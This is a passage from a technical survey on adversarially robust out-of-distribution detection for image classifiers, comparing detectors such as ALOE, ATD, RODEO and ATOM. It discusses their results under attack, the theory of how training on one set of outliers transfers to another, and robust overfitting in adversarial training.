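|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.987 / 0.507 | 0.960 / 0.681 | 0.990 / 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 0.983 / 0.495 | 0.948 / 0.659 | 0.977 / 0.787 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 0.851 / 0.219 | 0.925 / 0.598 | 0.962 / 0.702 |
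| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.835 / 0.266 | 0.879 / 0.390 | 0.830 / 0.382 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.788 / 0.161 | 0.820 / 0.371 | 0.756 / 0.378 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | – | – | 0.981 / 0.631 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | – | – | 0.951 / 0.656 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 0.750 / 0.124 | 0.833 / 0.400 | 0.930 / 0.666 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.740 / 0.181 | 0.725 / 0.276 | 0.769 / 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.436 / 0.013 | 0.575 / 0.121 | 0.615 / 0.290 |

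Four cells are empty because the published figures cannot be right. The original table gives ALOE and ATD the same LSUN and iSUN figures for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 against LSUN, it lists ATD at 0.681 under attack, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 0.494.

The remaining ALOE and ATD figures also deserve some caution. Wherever the two papers cover the same pair of datasets, their clean AUROCs agree to three decimal places. The later paper's AUROCs under attack are lower by exactly 0.009 in all eight cases with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and by exactly 0.017 in all four with CIFAR-100. Fresh attacks on different detectors and datasets would be unlikely to produce such a regular difference, so the later figures should not count as independent confirmation of the earlier ones.

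RODEO's AUROC under attack ranges from 0.851 on LSUN to 0.378 on CIFAR-100, with the same network, budget and attack. The attack reduces its separation by 1.0 to 1.3 on all five CIFAR-10 pairings, while its clean separation ranges from 0.7 to 2.3. As with ATD, most of the difference between datasets exists before the attack.

ImageNet-1k, with its thousand classes, is harder still. The same paper attacked these larger images at only 4/255, and none of the four earlier robust detectors (ATOM, ALOE, ATD and RODEO) kept an AUROC above 0.22 on any of five OOD datasets. ALOE, ATD and RODEO have mediocre clean AUROCs, between 0.68 and 0.79, and the attack also does more damage, reducing the separation of ATD and RODEO by 1.4 to 1.7 at half the usual budget. Larger images give an attacker many more pixel values to change, which may be part of the reason.

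Stoica and colleagues (2026) report clean results separately for near-OOD and far-OOD datasets, but they still average the results under attack over all the datasets.

### Near and far are only rough labels

House numbers are an exception to the pattern these tables seem to show, that robustness carries over to far-OOD data but not to near-OOD data. They look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs and show none of the same objects, yet under a two-sided attack ATD and RODEO do only marginally better on them than on CIFAR-100. ATD's clean AUROC is higher for house numbers (0.879 against 0.820 for CIFAR-100), but it falls further under attack.

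Even without an attack, house numbers can be harder to detect as outliers than CIFAR-100 images. In one configuration, Stoica and colleagues' detector, which doesn't use adversarial training, had a clean AUROC of 0.788 on house numbers and 0.841 on CIFAR-100.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the labels near-OOD and far-OOD are not well defined, because nobody has a measure of nearness that is independent of the model. They propose sorting images by how similar they are to the ID data in appearance and in meaning. This adds a third category, shifted images, which look different from the ID data but have the same meaning. The Birds dataset would be in this category for a CIFAR-10 detector, and it is debatable whether a good detector should flag it.

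Mukhoti and colleagues also argue that the standard pairs of datasets are too easy, since a vision transformer already reached an AUROC of about 0.96 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The pairs are easy only when the images are clean. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' test, which used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the transformer's AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.364 when they attacked the OOD images, and to 0.017 when they attacked both the ID and OOD images.

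### Holding out some classes of the same dataset

Images from different datasets differ in many ways besides their subject, such as resolution, framing and compression. An open-set test removes most of these differences by using a single dataset, with a random 60% of the classes as ID and the rest as OOD. A detector then has to distinguish ID from OOD images mainly by the objects in them. The test is repeated for several random splits.

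*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* gives such results for six datasets. The figures for the first four are identical to those Mirzaei and colleagues had already published, so they count as one set of measurements. Mirzaei and colleagues also included a classifier trained adversarially without outliers. The AUROCs are again given first for clean images, then with both in-distribution and outlier images attacked.

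| Dataset split | No outliers | ALOE | ATD | RODEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.802 / 0.361 | 0.795 / 0.373 | 0.687 / 0.565 | 0.972 / 0.850 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 0.725 / 0.298 | 0.726 / 0.285 | 0.596 / 0.421 | 0.877 / 0.653 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.652 / 0.206 | 0.524 / 0.256 | 0.490 / 0.324 | 0.796 / 0.627 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.617 / 0.179 | 0.498 / 0.182 | 0.505 / 0.361 | 0.641 / 0.353 |
| Imagenette (photographs) | – | 0.617 / 0.142 | 0.638 / 0.284 | 0.706 / 0.394 |
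| ADNI (brain scans) | – | 0.640 / 0.110 | 0.683 / 0.339 | 0.755 / 0.246 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ALOE and ATD are close to chance before anyone attacks them. ATD seems to lose little under attack on the CIFAR-10 split, going from 0.490 to 0.324, but a detector that cannot separate the clean images has no robustness worth preserving. (One that gave every image the same score would keep an AUROC of 0.5 under any attack.)

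The classifier trained without outliers does better than both on clean CIFAR images. Training on unrelated outliers may therefore have made new classes harder to detect, perhaps because the network could reject the training outliers using cues that the held-out classes lack. A high clean score is possible, since a vision transformer reached 0.968 on the CIFAR-10 split, but it had probably seen many of the held-out objects during pre-training, and its score fell to 0.016 under attack.

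RODEO does much better on most of these splits, but the test outliers may not be entirely new to it. It generates its training outliers from words close in meaning to the names of the ID classes. If cats are ID and dogs are not, "dog" is an obvious candidate, and nothing in the published procedure excludes it. RODEO's advantage over ATD also disappears on the attacked CIFAR-100 split, and on the brain scans it does worse than ATD under attack despite a better clean score.

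Mirzaei and colleagues also ran a narrower version of the test, in which one class at a time is ID and all the others are OOD. RODEO's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.874 on clean images and 0.702 under attack, better than on the 60/40 split. On CIFAR-100 it scored 0.796 and 0.621, compared with 0.641 and 0.353 on the split. A single class is easier to separate from the rest than sixty classes are. House numbers were again the exception, at 0.786 on clean images and 0.338 under attack, while the handwritten digits of MNIST gave 0.994 and 0.946.

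### Why clean detection fails on new outliers

The clean scores are low partly because a network learns the features that help with its training task, and these may not include the ones that reveal a new class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which can do its task without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When dogs appeared as outliers, a detector based on distances between the network's features had an AUROC of only 0.537.

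Training on outliers helps if they happen to make the network learn the right features. The same paper tested this by training a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an extra outlier class of cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the outlier class. ATOM and RODEO also use an extra class for outliers, so the result is directly relevant to them, although this network was not adversarially trained.

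The paper's test on a larger network, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, supports the point. Using only the 32 feature directions that best described one OOD dataset together with the ID data improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs. There may be no single set of features that is best for all outliers, and adversarial training restricts the choice further because it discourages features that small perturbations can change.

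Outlier exposure can also fail on data that looks easy to detect. With a subset of ImageNet classes as the training outliers, it improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection on most of the new-class datasets in the 2025 paper, but not on MNIST. The paper's explanation is that handwritten digits differ too much from natural photographs. ATD did very well on MNIST, so digits are not a problem for every method. Still, the failure shows that a dataset can differ greatly from both the ID data and what the network learned from the training outliers.

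One response is to use more outliers, but *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises outlier exposure for depending on excessively large auxiliary datasets. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE's approach works only when the training outliers closely resemble the test outliers, a condition they consider unusual in practice.

### From noise to photographs

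Noise is a more demanding starting point for transfer than photographs. Hein and colleagues trained ACET without any outlier photographs. They made half of the training outliers by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from uniform noise, then blurred them all and stretched the contrast. The table compares ACET with ordinary training and with training on the same noise without an attack, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

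| OOD data | Ordinary training | Clean noise | Attacked noise (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise, attacked at 0.3 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

ACET detects noise almost perfectly even under a very large attack, but it detects photographs no better than ordinary training does. It detects house numbers much better, possibly because they are often blurred and simple, like the training noise. Training on clean noise brings nearly the same improvement, so little of the gain comes from the adversarial part. The pattern is the same with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. When the ID data were house numbers, detection of photographs did improve, with AUROC rising from 0.945 to 0.997 for classrooms and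 from 0.938 to 0.973 for CIFAR-10. Noise may be an adequate substitute for photographs in training when the ID images are simple.

Hein and colleagues attacked the noise but not the photographs, so their results leave open whether the robustness reaches photographs. Mirzaei and colleagues' one-class test gives a discouraging answer. They adversarially trained the same kind of detector with either Gaussian noise or ImageNet photographs as the outliers:

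| ID data (one class at a time) | Noise outliers | ImageNet outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.644 / 0.152 | 0.873 / 0.693 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.627 / 0.150 | 0.930 / 0.820 |
| MNIST | 0.601 / 0.116 | 0.900 / 0.428 |

The CIFAR-10 detector trained on noise starts 0.229 lower on clean images than the one trained on photographs, and it then loses 0.492 to the attack, compared with 0.180. Its clean scores are poor, and the attack also moves its scores more easily, reducing the separation by 1.4 instead of 0.6. The training noise lacked ACET's blurring, which might have helped a little but is unlikely to close a gap of this size.

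Training on natural outliers may work better than training on noise, even for resisting attacks that start from noise. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) compared ACET trained on 80 Million Tiny Images with a version trained on uniform noise at a budget of 0.3. The noise-trained version was worse at detecting ordinary OOD datasets. It was also worse in a worst-case test around uniform noise images, even though it was trained on uniform noise. The attack used in training also seems to have differed, so the noise may not fully explain the results.

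### Guarantees for images from new datasets

All the attacked scores so far depend on how well PGD searched. Certified detectors avoid this by computing an upper limit on the network's confidence over the whole L-infinity ball around an image. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) computes this limit for the detector GOOD using interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker could give it and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. Training then lowers the limit for a set of outliers.

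Anyone can compute the limit for a new image, and if it is low, no attack within the budget can make the network confident about that image. No theorem guarantees that the limit will be low on a new dataset, but the paper reports that low limits did carry over from the training outliers to other datasets. A network trained on handwritten digits separated them from handwritten letters, which were not in its training data. Letters are a fairly hard near-OOD case for digits, though both are much simpler than photographs.

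ProoD, a successor to GOOD, was designed to keep the guarantees without GOOD's disadvantages. According to *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), it has almost no loss in classification accuracy or clean detection. These detectors give the strongest evidence that robustness can extend to unseen outliers, but only for small perturbations. At the usual budget of 8/255, Azizmalayeri and colleagues judge that certified defences cannot yet compete with adversarial training.

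## Which training outliers make robustness carry further, and why?

Robustness on unseen outliers depends on what the network has to learn from the training outliers. Several papers give conditions under which training on one set of outliers helps a detector handle another. Their guarantees either hold only for very simple detectors or are too weak to use, but they suggest which properties of the training outliers matter.

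### When one set of outliers can stand in for another

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, the first version of the ALOE paper, adapted a theorem about models that train on one distribution and face another. Let $U$ be the distribution of the training outliers and $Q$ that of the new ones. A detector $G$ makes an error on an image if any permitted perturbation leads it to the wrong decision. Write $L_U(G)$ and $L_Q(G)$ for its error rates on the two sets of outliers, and $R_U(G)$ and $R_Q(G)$ for the average of each with its error rate on ID images. Then

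$$R_Q(G)\;\le\;\min_{G^*}R_Q(G^*)\;+\;R_U(G)\;+\;\tfrac12\,d(Q,U),$$

where the divergence is

$$d(Q,U)=\max_{G,G'}\Big\{\big[L_Q(G)-L_Q(G')\big]-\big[L_U(G)-L_U(G')\big]\Big\}$$

and the minimum and maximum run over every detector that the network could represent. The divergence is small when any detector that beats another on the training outliers also beats it, by about as much, on the new ones.

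The proof compares $G$ with $G^*$, the detector that does best on the new outliers. The ID images are the same for $U$ and $Q$, so the errors on them cancel, and the gap between $G$ and $G^*$ can grow by at most $\tfrac12 d$ from $U$ to $Q$. A detector that accepts everything has an average error of 1/2, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1/2. This requires a divergence below 1, and the divergence can be as large as 2.

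Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three discs of radius 1 on a plane. The ID data fill a disc centred on the origin, the training outliers a disc centred three units above it, and the new outliers a disc centred three units to its right. The attack can move any point by 0.1. The detector must be a circle centred on the origin that accepts every point inside it. Attacked training outliers can come within 1.9 of the origin, so training rules out any circle with a larger radius. The new outliers lie at the same distances from the origin, so every circle makes the same errors on both sets and the divergence is zero.

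If the detector can also be a straight line, the guarantee no longer holds. A detector that flags every point more than 1.5 above the origin is perfect on the attacked training data but accepts all the new outliers. One that flags points more than 1.5 to the right does the opposite. This pair gives a divergence of 2, although the data and the attack have not changed.

Neural networks can represent far more boundaries than circles and lines, so the divergence between two real outlier datasets is probably close to 2, which would make the bound useless. Comparing only networks that do well on the training outliers doesn't help, because the divergence is then roughly the gap between the worst and best error rates on the new outliers, which is what the bound was supposed to predict.

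The theorem does explain why training should perturb the outliers. If it uses them clean, a low training error limits only the clean error on new outliers, which fits the collapse of plain outlier exposure under attack. (The appendix of this version also confirms that Chen and colleagues trained separate networks for each budget in their comparison from 1/255 to 4/255.)

### Outliers on every side

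For ATOM, Chen and colleagues proved a stronger result in a more specific model. The ID data follow a Gaussian distribution $N(\mu,\sigma^2 I)$ in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, nearly all such points lie at about the same distance from the mean, $\sigma\sqrt d$. The test OOD data can follow any distribution that lies almost entirely farther from $\mu$ than

$$\tau=\sigma\sqrt d+\sigma\gamma+\varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

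Here $\gamma$ sets a safety margin, and $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is the greatest Euclidean distance that an L-infinity attack can move an image. The detector accepts everything inside a ball. If the ball has centre $\mu$ and radius $\sigma\sqrt d+\sigma\gamma$, the detector rejects very few ID images, and an attack can move an outlier into the ball only if the outlier started within $\tau$ of the mean. The model does not include attacks on ID images.

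The centre is hard to find from limited data. Chen and colleagues assume a large pool of training outliers in which most are obvious and far from the ID data, a small share are actually ID images, and another small share lie on a sphere just outside the ID data. Only those on the sphere are informative. Their procedure estimates a centre and radius from the ID images and discards outliers that are very close to this centre or very far from it. It then adjusts the centre so that attacks can bring as few of the remaining outliers as possible near it.

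They state in Proposition 1 that, with enough data, the resulting detector is almost certain to have low error on ID images and on every OOD distribution the model allows, including those quite unlike the training pool. The detector also needs fewer ID images than one trained without outliers, by a factor of $\gamma^2$.

The guarantee requires the informative outliers to surround the ID data. Their density can vary, but it must be at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the uniform density everywhere on the sphere. To see why in one dimension, suppose the ID images lie within 5 of zero, outliers lie at 14 and −14, an attack can move an outlier by 1, and the detector accepts everything within 11 of a centre $u$. Any centre from −6 to 6 accepts all the ID images. Training only on the outliers at 14 rules out centres of 2 and above but still allows centres as low as −6. With the centre at −6, the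 detector accepts everything from −17 to 5, including the clean outliers at −14. Training on both sides leaves only centres between −2 and 2, all of which accept the ID images and reject the outliers even under attack.

Mirzaei and colleagues proved a similar result for data with almost no spread. If all the training outliers are in one place, the detector misses every test outlier that is equally far away in the opposite direction. If the training outliers cover a whole sphere around the ID data, the best boundary is a sphere of half that radius, which catches test outliers in every direction.

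The sample sizes in the ATOM theorem are far from practical. In the paper's example with $\gamma=d^{1/8}$, images of CIFAR-10's size would require about 55 ID examples instead of about 413, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the required number of outliers grows like $\exp(C\gamma^4)$, which is about $10^{24}$ even if the constant $C$ is only 1. Another condition limits the perturbation budget to about 0.15/255 if pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. In this model, spreading the informative outliers evenly over the sphere reduces the required number of outliers to about 41,000 if a tenth of the pool is informative, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

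Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested one-sided outliers on a small neural network with two-dimensional data. The real outliers lay on one side of the ID data, and randomly generated points, which were replaced at every epoch (one pass through the training data), were scattered over the plane. Training with attacks on both the ID data and the real outliers widened the margin around the ID data only in the directions without real outliers. On the side with real outliers, a wider margin around the ID data would have left less room for one around the outliers. Attacking the generated points did not make the network robust on outliers, perhaps because the points kept changing.

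ATD uses generated outliers to cover cases that real outliers miss. Its generator imitates the feature vectors that the HAT classifier computes from images, which is easier than imitating the images themselves. The discriminator learns to separate attacked ID images from both attacked food photographs and the generated features. Training does not attack the generated features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator.

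Azizmalayeri and colleagues hope that an ideal generator would cover a broad range of OOD data. But the generator can most reliably fool the discriminator by copying the ID features exactly, and its "outliers" would then be mislabeled ID examples. ATD was more robust than HAT on most unseen datasets, but that comparison does not separate the effect of the generated features from that of the food photographs.

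### Choosing outliers by difficulty

ATOM's outlier mining is a practical version of the filtering step in the theorem. Before each epoch, it draws $N=400{,}000$ images at random from 80 Million Tiny Images (TinyImages) and computes their outlier scores with the current network. It sorts the images from lowest score (hardest) to highest (easiest), then trains for one epoch on $n=100{,}000$ consecutive images starting at position $qN$. Setting $q=0$ selects the hardest quarter, $q=0.125$ skips the hardest 50,000, and $q=0.75$ selects the easiest quarter. ATOM scores clean images and applies the attack afterwards.

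Chen and colleagues introduced outlier mining because random outliers soon stop being useful. Without mining, the CIFAR-10 network learned to score most training outliers close to 1, so a random sample contained few images it could still learn from.

They chose $q$ using held-out TinyImages photographs, not the test OOD data. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR on unseen OOD datasets attacked at 8/255 for each value of $q$ they tried. The first row comes from their ablation without mining.

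| Training outliers | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | – | 44.31% | 70.33% |
| $q=0$ (hardest quarter) | 7.02% | 36.80% | 68.32% |
| $q=0.125$ | 39.61% | 20.55% | 34.66% |
| $q=0.25$ | 52.39% | 24.93% | 40.37% |
| $q=0.5$ | 59.72% | 22.39% | 38.72% |
| $q=0.75$ (easiest quarter) | 66.20% | 21.87% | 62.66% |

For house numbers, harder outliers are clearly better. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the hardest quarter is a poor choice, probably because it contains images mislabelled as outliers. Both datasets are labelled subsets of TinyImages. Chen and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the pool, but near-duplicates and other pictures of the same kinds of object remain. The network correctly gives these pictures low outlier scores, so they rank among the hardest outliers.

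The CIFAR-10 column suggests that mining helps against attacks mainly by leaving out the hardest images. The two selections that include the hardest eighth of the pool have FPRs of 37% and 44% under attack, while the other four have FPRs between 20% and 25%. Among those four, even the easiest quarter does about as well as the others. Difficulty still matters on clean images, where the FPR rises from 1.69% at $q=0.125$ to 5.35% at $q=0.75$. On CIFAR-100, outliers can evidently be too hard or too easy. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but detectors on both CIFAR datasets do much worse when the hardest images are included.

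Comparing held-out TinyImages photographs with the six test datasets also gives a rough estimate of how much robustness is lost on outliers from new sources. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and $q=0.125$, ATOM accepted 5.42% of attacked outliers from the held-out set and 20.55% from the test datasets. At the other values of $q$, the gap was between 6 and 15 percentage points. With the chosen settings for the other ID datasets, there was almost no gap (36.76% against 38.72% for CIFAR-100, and 8.08% against 7.02% for house numbers). The comparison is imperfect because the held-out set probably also contains some ID images mislabelled as outliers. Still, a source as varied as TinyImages can contain outliers at least as hard as those in the test datasets.

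### A different pool of photographs

Chen and colleagues also replaced TinyImages with ImageNet-RC, the downsized ImageNet crops from their corruption tests. Some ImageNet classes overlap with CIFAR classes, but they argue that a small crop seldom shows the object. With this pool, $q=0$ was best for all three ID datasets, which supports the view that mislabelled images had made the hardest TinyImages outliers harmful.

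The change had mixed effects on clean detection, as these FPRs show:

| ID data | Detector | TinyImages | ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 3.66% | 9.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 12.28% | 10.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.69% | 4.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 49.21% | 18.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 50.93% | 19.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.30% | 15.49% |

On CIFAR-100, ATOM's FPR halved, but outlier exposure and ACET improved more, so the gains came from the new pool rather than from mining. On CIFAR-10, ATOM and outlier exposure got worse on clean images, although both improved under attack. The best pool for detection on clean images may therefore not be the best for robustness.

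The choice of outlier pool can matter more than how images are selected from it. Under the L-infinity attack, ACET with random ImageNet-RC crops had a lower FPR on both CIFAR datasets than ATOM with mined TinyImages outliers. Part of the gain may be specific to these tests, because close crops of photographs probably resemble the textures and cropped scenes among the test datasets more than whole pictures of objects do.

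### RODEO's generated outliers

Mirzaei and colleagues argue that training outliers should be diverse, close to the ID data and different in meaning. RODEO tries to produce such outliers by altering the ID images themselves, in these steps:

1. For each ID class name, it looks up words with similar meanings, such as "nail" for "screw", and drops any that are too similar. It adds phrases for damaged versions of the object, such as "a photo of a broken screw".
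2. It adds noise to an ID training image, stopping well short of pure noise. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then reconstructs the picture. At each step, CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, steers the result towards one of the chosen words.
3. It discards the new image if CLIP finds that it still matches the original class name too well.
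4. It adversarially trains a classifier with an extra outlier class, attacking both the ID images and the generated ones.

The amount of noise varies at random, which makes the outliers more diverse. An outlier keeps much of the original picture when there is little noise and can change substantially when there is more.

In an ablation, Mirzaei and colleagues kept the detector and changed only the source of the training outliers. One class at a time was ID and the rest were OOD. (For the medical scans, the task was to detect abnormal ones.) The attack altered both sides, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 2/255 for the larger scans. These are the AUROCs, clean and then attacked:

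| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.873 / 0.693 | 0.900 / 0.428 | 0.618 / 0.013 | 0.627 / 0.234 |
| Mixup | 0.594 / 0.308 | 0.596 / 0.017 | 0.544 / 0.206 | 0.692 / 0.502 |
| FITYMI | 0.295 / 0.155 | 0.760 / 0.511 | 0.637 / 0.069 | 0.427 / 0.124 |
| GOE | 0.674 / 0.380 | 0.803 / 0.583 | 0.715 / 0.014 | 0.396 / 0.137 |
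| Dream-OOD | 0.582 / 0.247 | 0.805 / 0.514 | 0.699 / 0.012 | 0.441 / 0.001 |
| RODEO | 0.874 / 0.702 | 0.994 / 0.946 | 0.873 / 0.686 | 0.796 / 0.583 |

Mixup blends ImageNet photographs with ID images. FITYMI trains a diffusion model on the ID data but stops early, so that the generated images resemble ID images with visible flaws. GOE and Dream-OOD use pre-trained image generators to produce unlikely variants of the ID data.

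RODEO's advantage is very large on digits and scans but almost absent on CIFAR-10, where using ordinary ImageNet photographs as outliers works nearly as well. This may be because a broad collection of photographs already surrounds the CIFAR-10 classes fairly well. Such a collection can't surround a set of brain scans in the same way, so outliers made from scans add examples the photographs lack.

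Unlike the ImageNet baseline, RODEO also uses the class names and a model that links words to images. This extra information did not always help. On a dataset of industrial defects, RODEO's AUROC was 0.615 on clean images and 0.149 under attack, even though its prompts named cracks, scratches and holes.

### Do near outliers transfer best?

Papers on robust detection often recommend training outliers close to the ID data. To test this, Mirzaei and colleagues retrained ALOE and ATD for CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet, house numbers, digits or Gaussian noise as the training outliers, and tested them on CIFAR-100. Detection was notably worse with the last three, especially under attack. But TinyImageNet resembles both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so we can't tell from this experiment whether training outliers help because they are close to the ID data or because they are close to the test outliers. Testing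 the same detectors on digits would help to separate the two explanations.

Their theorem on distance has a similar limitation. It places ID data around the origin, test outliers around a point $a$ and training outliers around $a'$, all with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary for the training data lies halfway to $a'$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $a'$, and the attack can move any point by $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean distance, the error rates are

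$$\text{ID: }1-\Phi\Big(\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\varepsilon\Big),\qquad \text{outliers: }1-\Phi\Big(\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta-\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\varepsilon\Big).$$

Mirzaei and colleagues proved that, for small $\varepsilon$, the total error grows as the training outliers move away, but they assumed that these are never closer than the test outliers. Dropping that assumption gives a different picture. With the test outliers at a distance of 4 and a budget of 0.5, the formula gives:

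| Distance of training outliers | Angle to test outliers | ID images rejected | Test outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0° | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 0° | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 0° | 0.02% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 60° | 6.7% | 69.1% |

Training outliers that are too close to the ID images do as much harm as ones that are too far away, but they harm performance on ID images rather than on outliers. In this model, the best distance is that of the test outliers, which nobody knows in advance. Training outliers that lie in the wrong direction can also do as much harm as ones that are twice as far away.

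In the model, the distance to $a'$ does not affect AUROC. The detector scores an image by its position along the line towards $a'$, so moving $a'$ farther out shifts the threshold but does not change the order of the scores, which only the angle can change. The theorem therefore cannot explain why distant outliers led to lower AUROCs in the experiments. A more likely explanation is that networks can separate digits or noise from photographs using crude features, which do not help when the outliers are also photographs.

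A score that combines closeness and diversity does not predict robustness reliably either. On the one Mirzaei and colleagues used, where higher is better, Mixup outliers scored 3.34 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs 3.21, but under attack the detector trained on Mixup had an AUROC of 0.308 and the one trained on ImageNet had 0.693. A Mixup outlier is a blend that still contains part of an ID image, so training the network to call it an outlier probably teaches it to reject some ID features. FITYMI's AUROC of 0.295 on clean CIFAR-10 images is worse than chance, which would make sense if real ID images look more like FITYMI's flawed copies than real outliers do.

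On this evidence, the breadth of the training outliers matters more than their closeness to the ID data. Near outliers help when the general pool is far from the ID data, as with scans, or contains hardly any ID images, as with house numbers. When the pool overlaps with the ID classes, the nearest examples are also the most likely to be mislabelled as outliers. Adversarial training may make these errors more harmful, because it also trains the detector to label every permitted perturbation of a mislabelled image as an outlier.

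Filtering out mislabelled images also removes some of the most useful outliers. ATOM skips the hardest eighth of images, whether they are near-duplicates of CIFAR trucks or unusual vehicles that would make good outliers. RODEO sets its minimum distance for words at the average distance between ImageNet class names in CLIP's representation. Most pairs of those names are unrelated, so applied strictly, the limit would probably discard "dog" as too close to "cat", even though RODEO is meant to generate such near outliers.

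## Does adversarial outlier training overfit as robust classifiers do?

Robustness on new outliers may also depend on how long the network trains. A network overfits when further training improves its results on the training data but worsens them on new data. Long training usually does little harm to ordinary image classifiers, but it makes adversarially trained classifiers overfit, so detectors trained on attacked outliers might overfit too.

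### Robust overfitting in classifiers

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) were the first to study this overfitting systematically, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained classifiers with PGD to convergence on four datasets and tracked the robust error, the share of attacked test images that the network misclassifies.

Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, cutting the learning rate to a tenth after epochs 100 and 150. The error on attacked test images dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. Clean test error did not reveal it, because that error improved slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

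| Dataset | Attack | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | L-infinity, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

(The final ImageNet figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of about nine points over the last five epochs.)

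Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the curves smoother but did not prevent overfitting. Larger networks also overfitted, although they reached lower errors.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which uses the network saved at the epoch with the lowest robust error. TRADES's apparent advantage over plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 depended on early stopping. The reported robust error for TRADES was 43.4%, but it rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture under the same kind of attack.

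Choosing the epoch by its test error lets the test data influence training, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop. On a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, close to the best epoch's 46.7%. Penalizing large weights, blanking out patches of images and blending images together all did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 automatically labelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the network showed no severe overfitting, and its best epoch had an error of 40.2%.

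The main suspected causes of robust overfitting, according to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), are a sharp loss landscape, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and memorisation of training examples that the network cannot classify robustly. Early stopping and averaging the weights over training help only partly. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) found no robust overfitting at small perturbation budgets but a great deal at large ones, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found it fairly mild at 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets. Researchers do not yet agree on an explanation. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists recent accounts based on the stability of the training algorithm, the course of training and the complexity of what the network has to represent.

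### Sudden collapse with one-step attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces PGD's many small steps with one large step, so adversarial training takes much less compute. But the network can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues saw it on CIFAR-10 with a step of 10/255. A step of 7/255 prevented this, but ordinary robust overfitting still raised the error from 53.7% to 59.8%.

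Catastrophic overfitting can be seen on the training images, because an attack stronger than the one used in training succeeds on them. Robust overfitting appears only on new images, and it happens even when the test attack is the same as the training attack.

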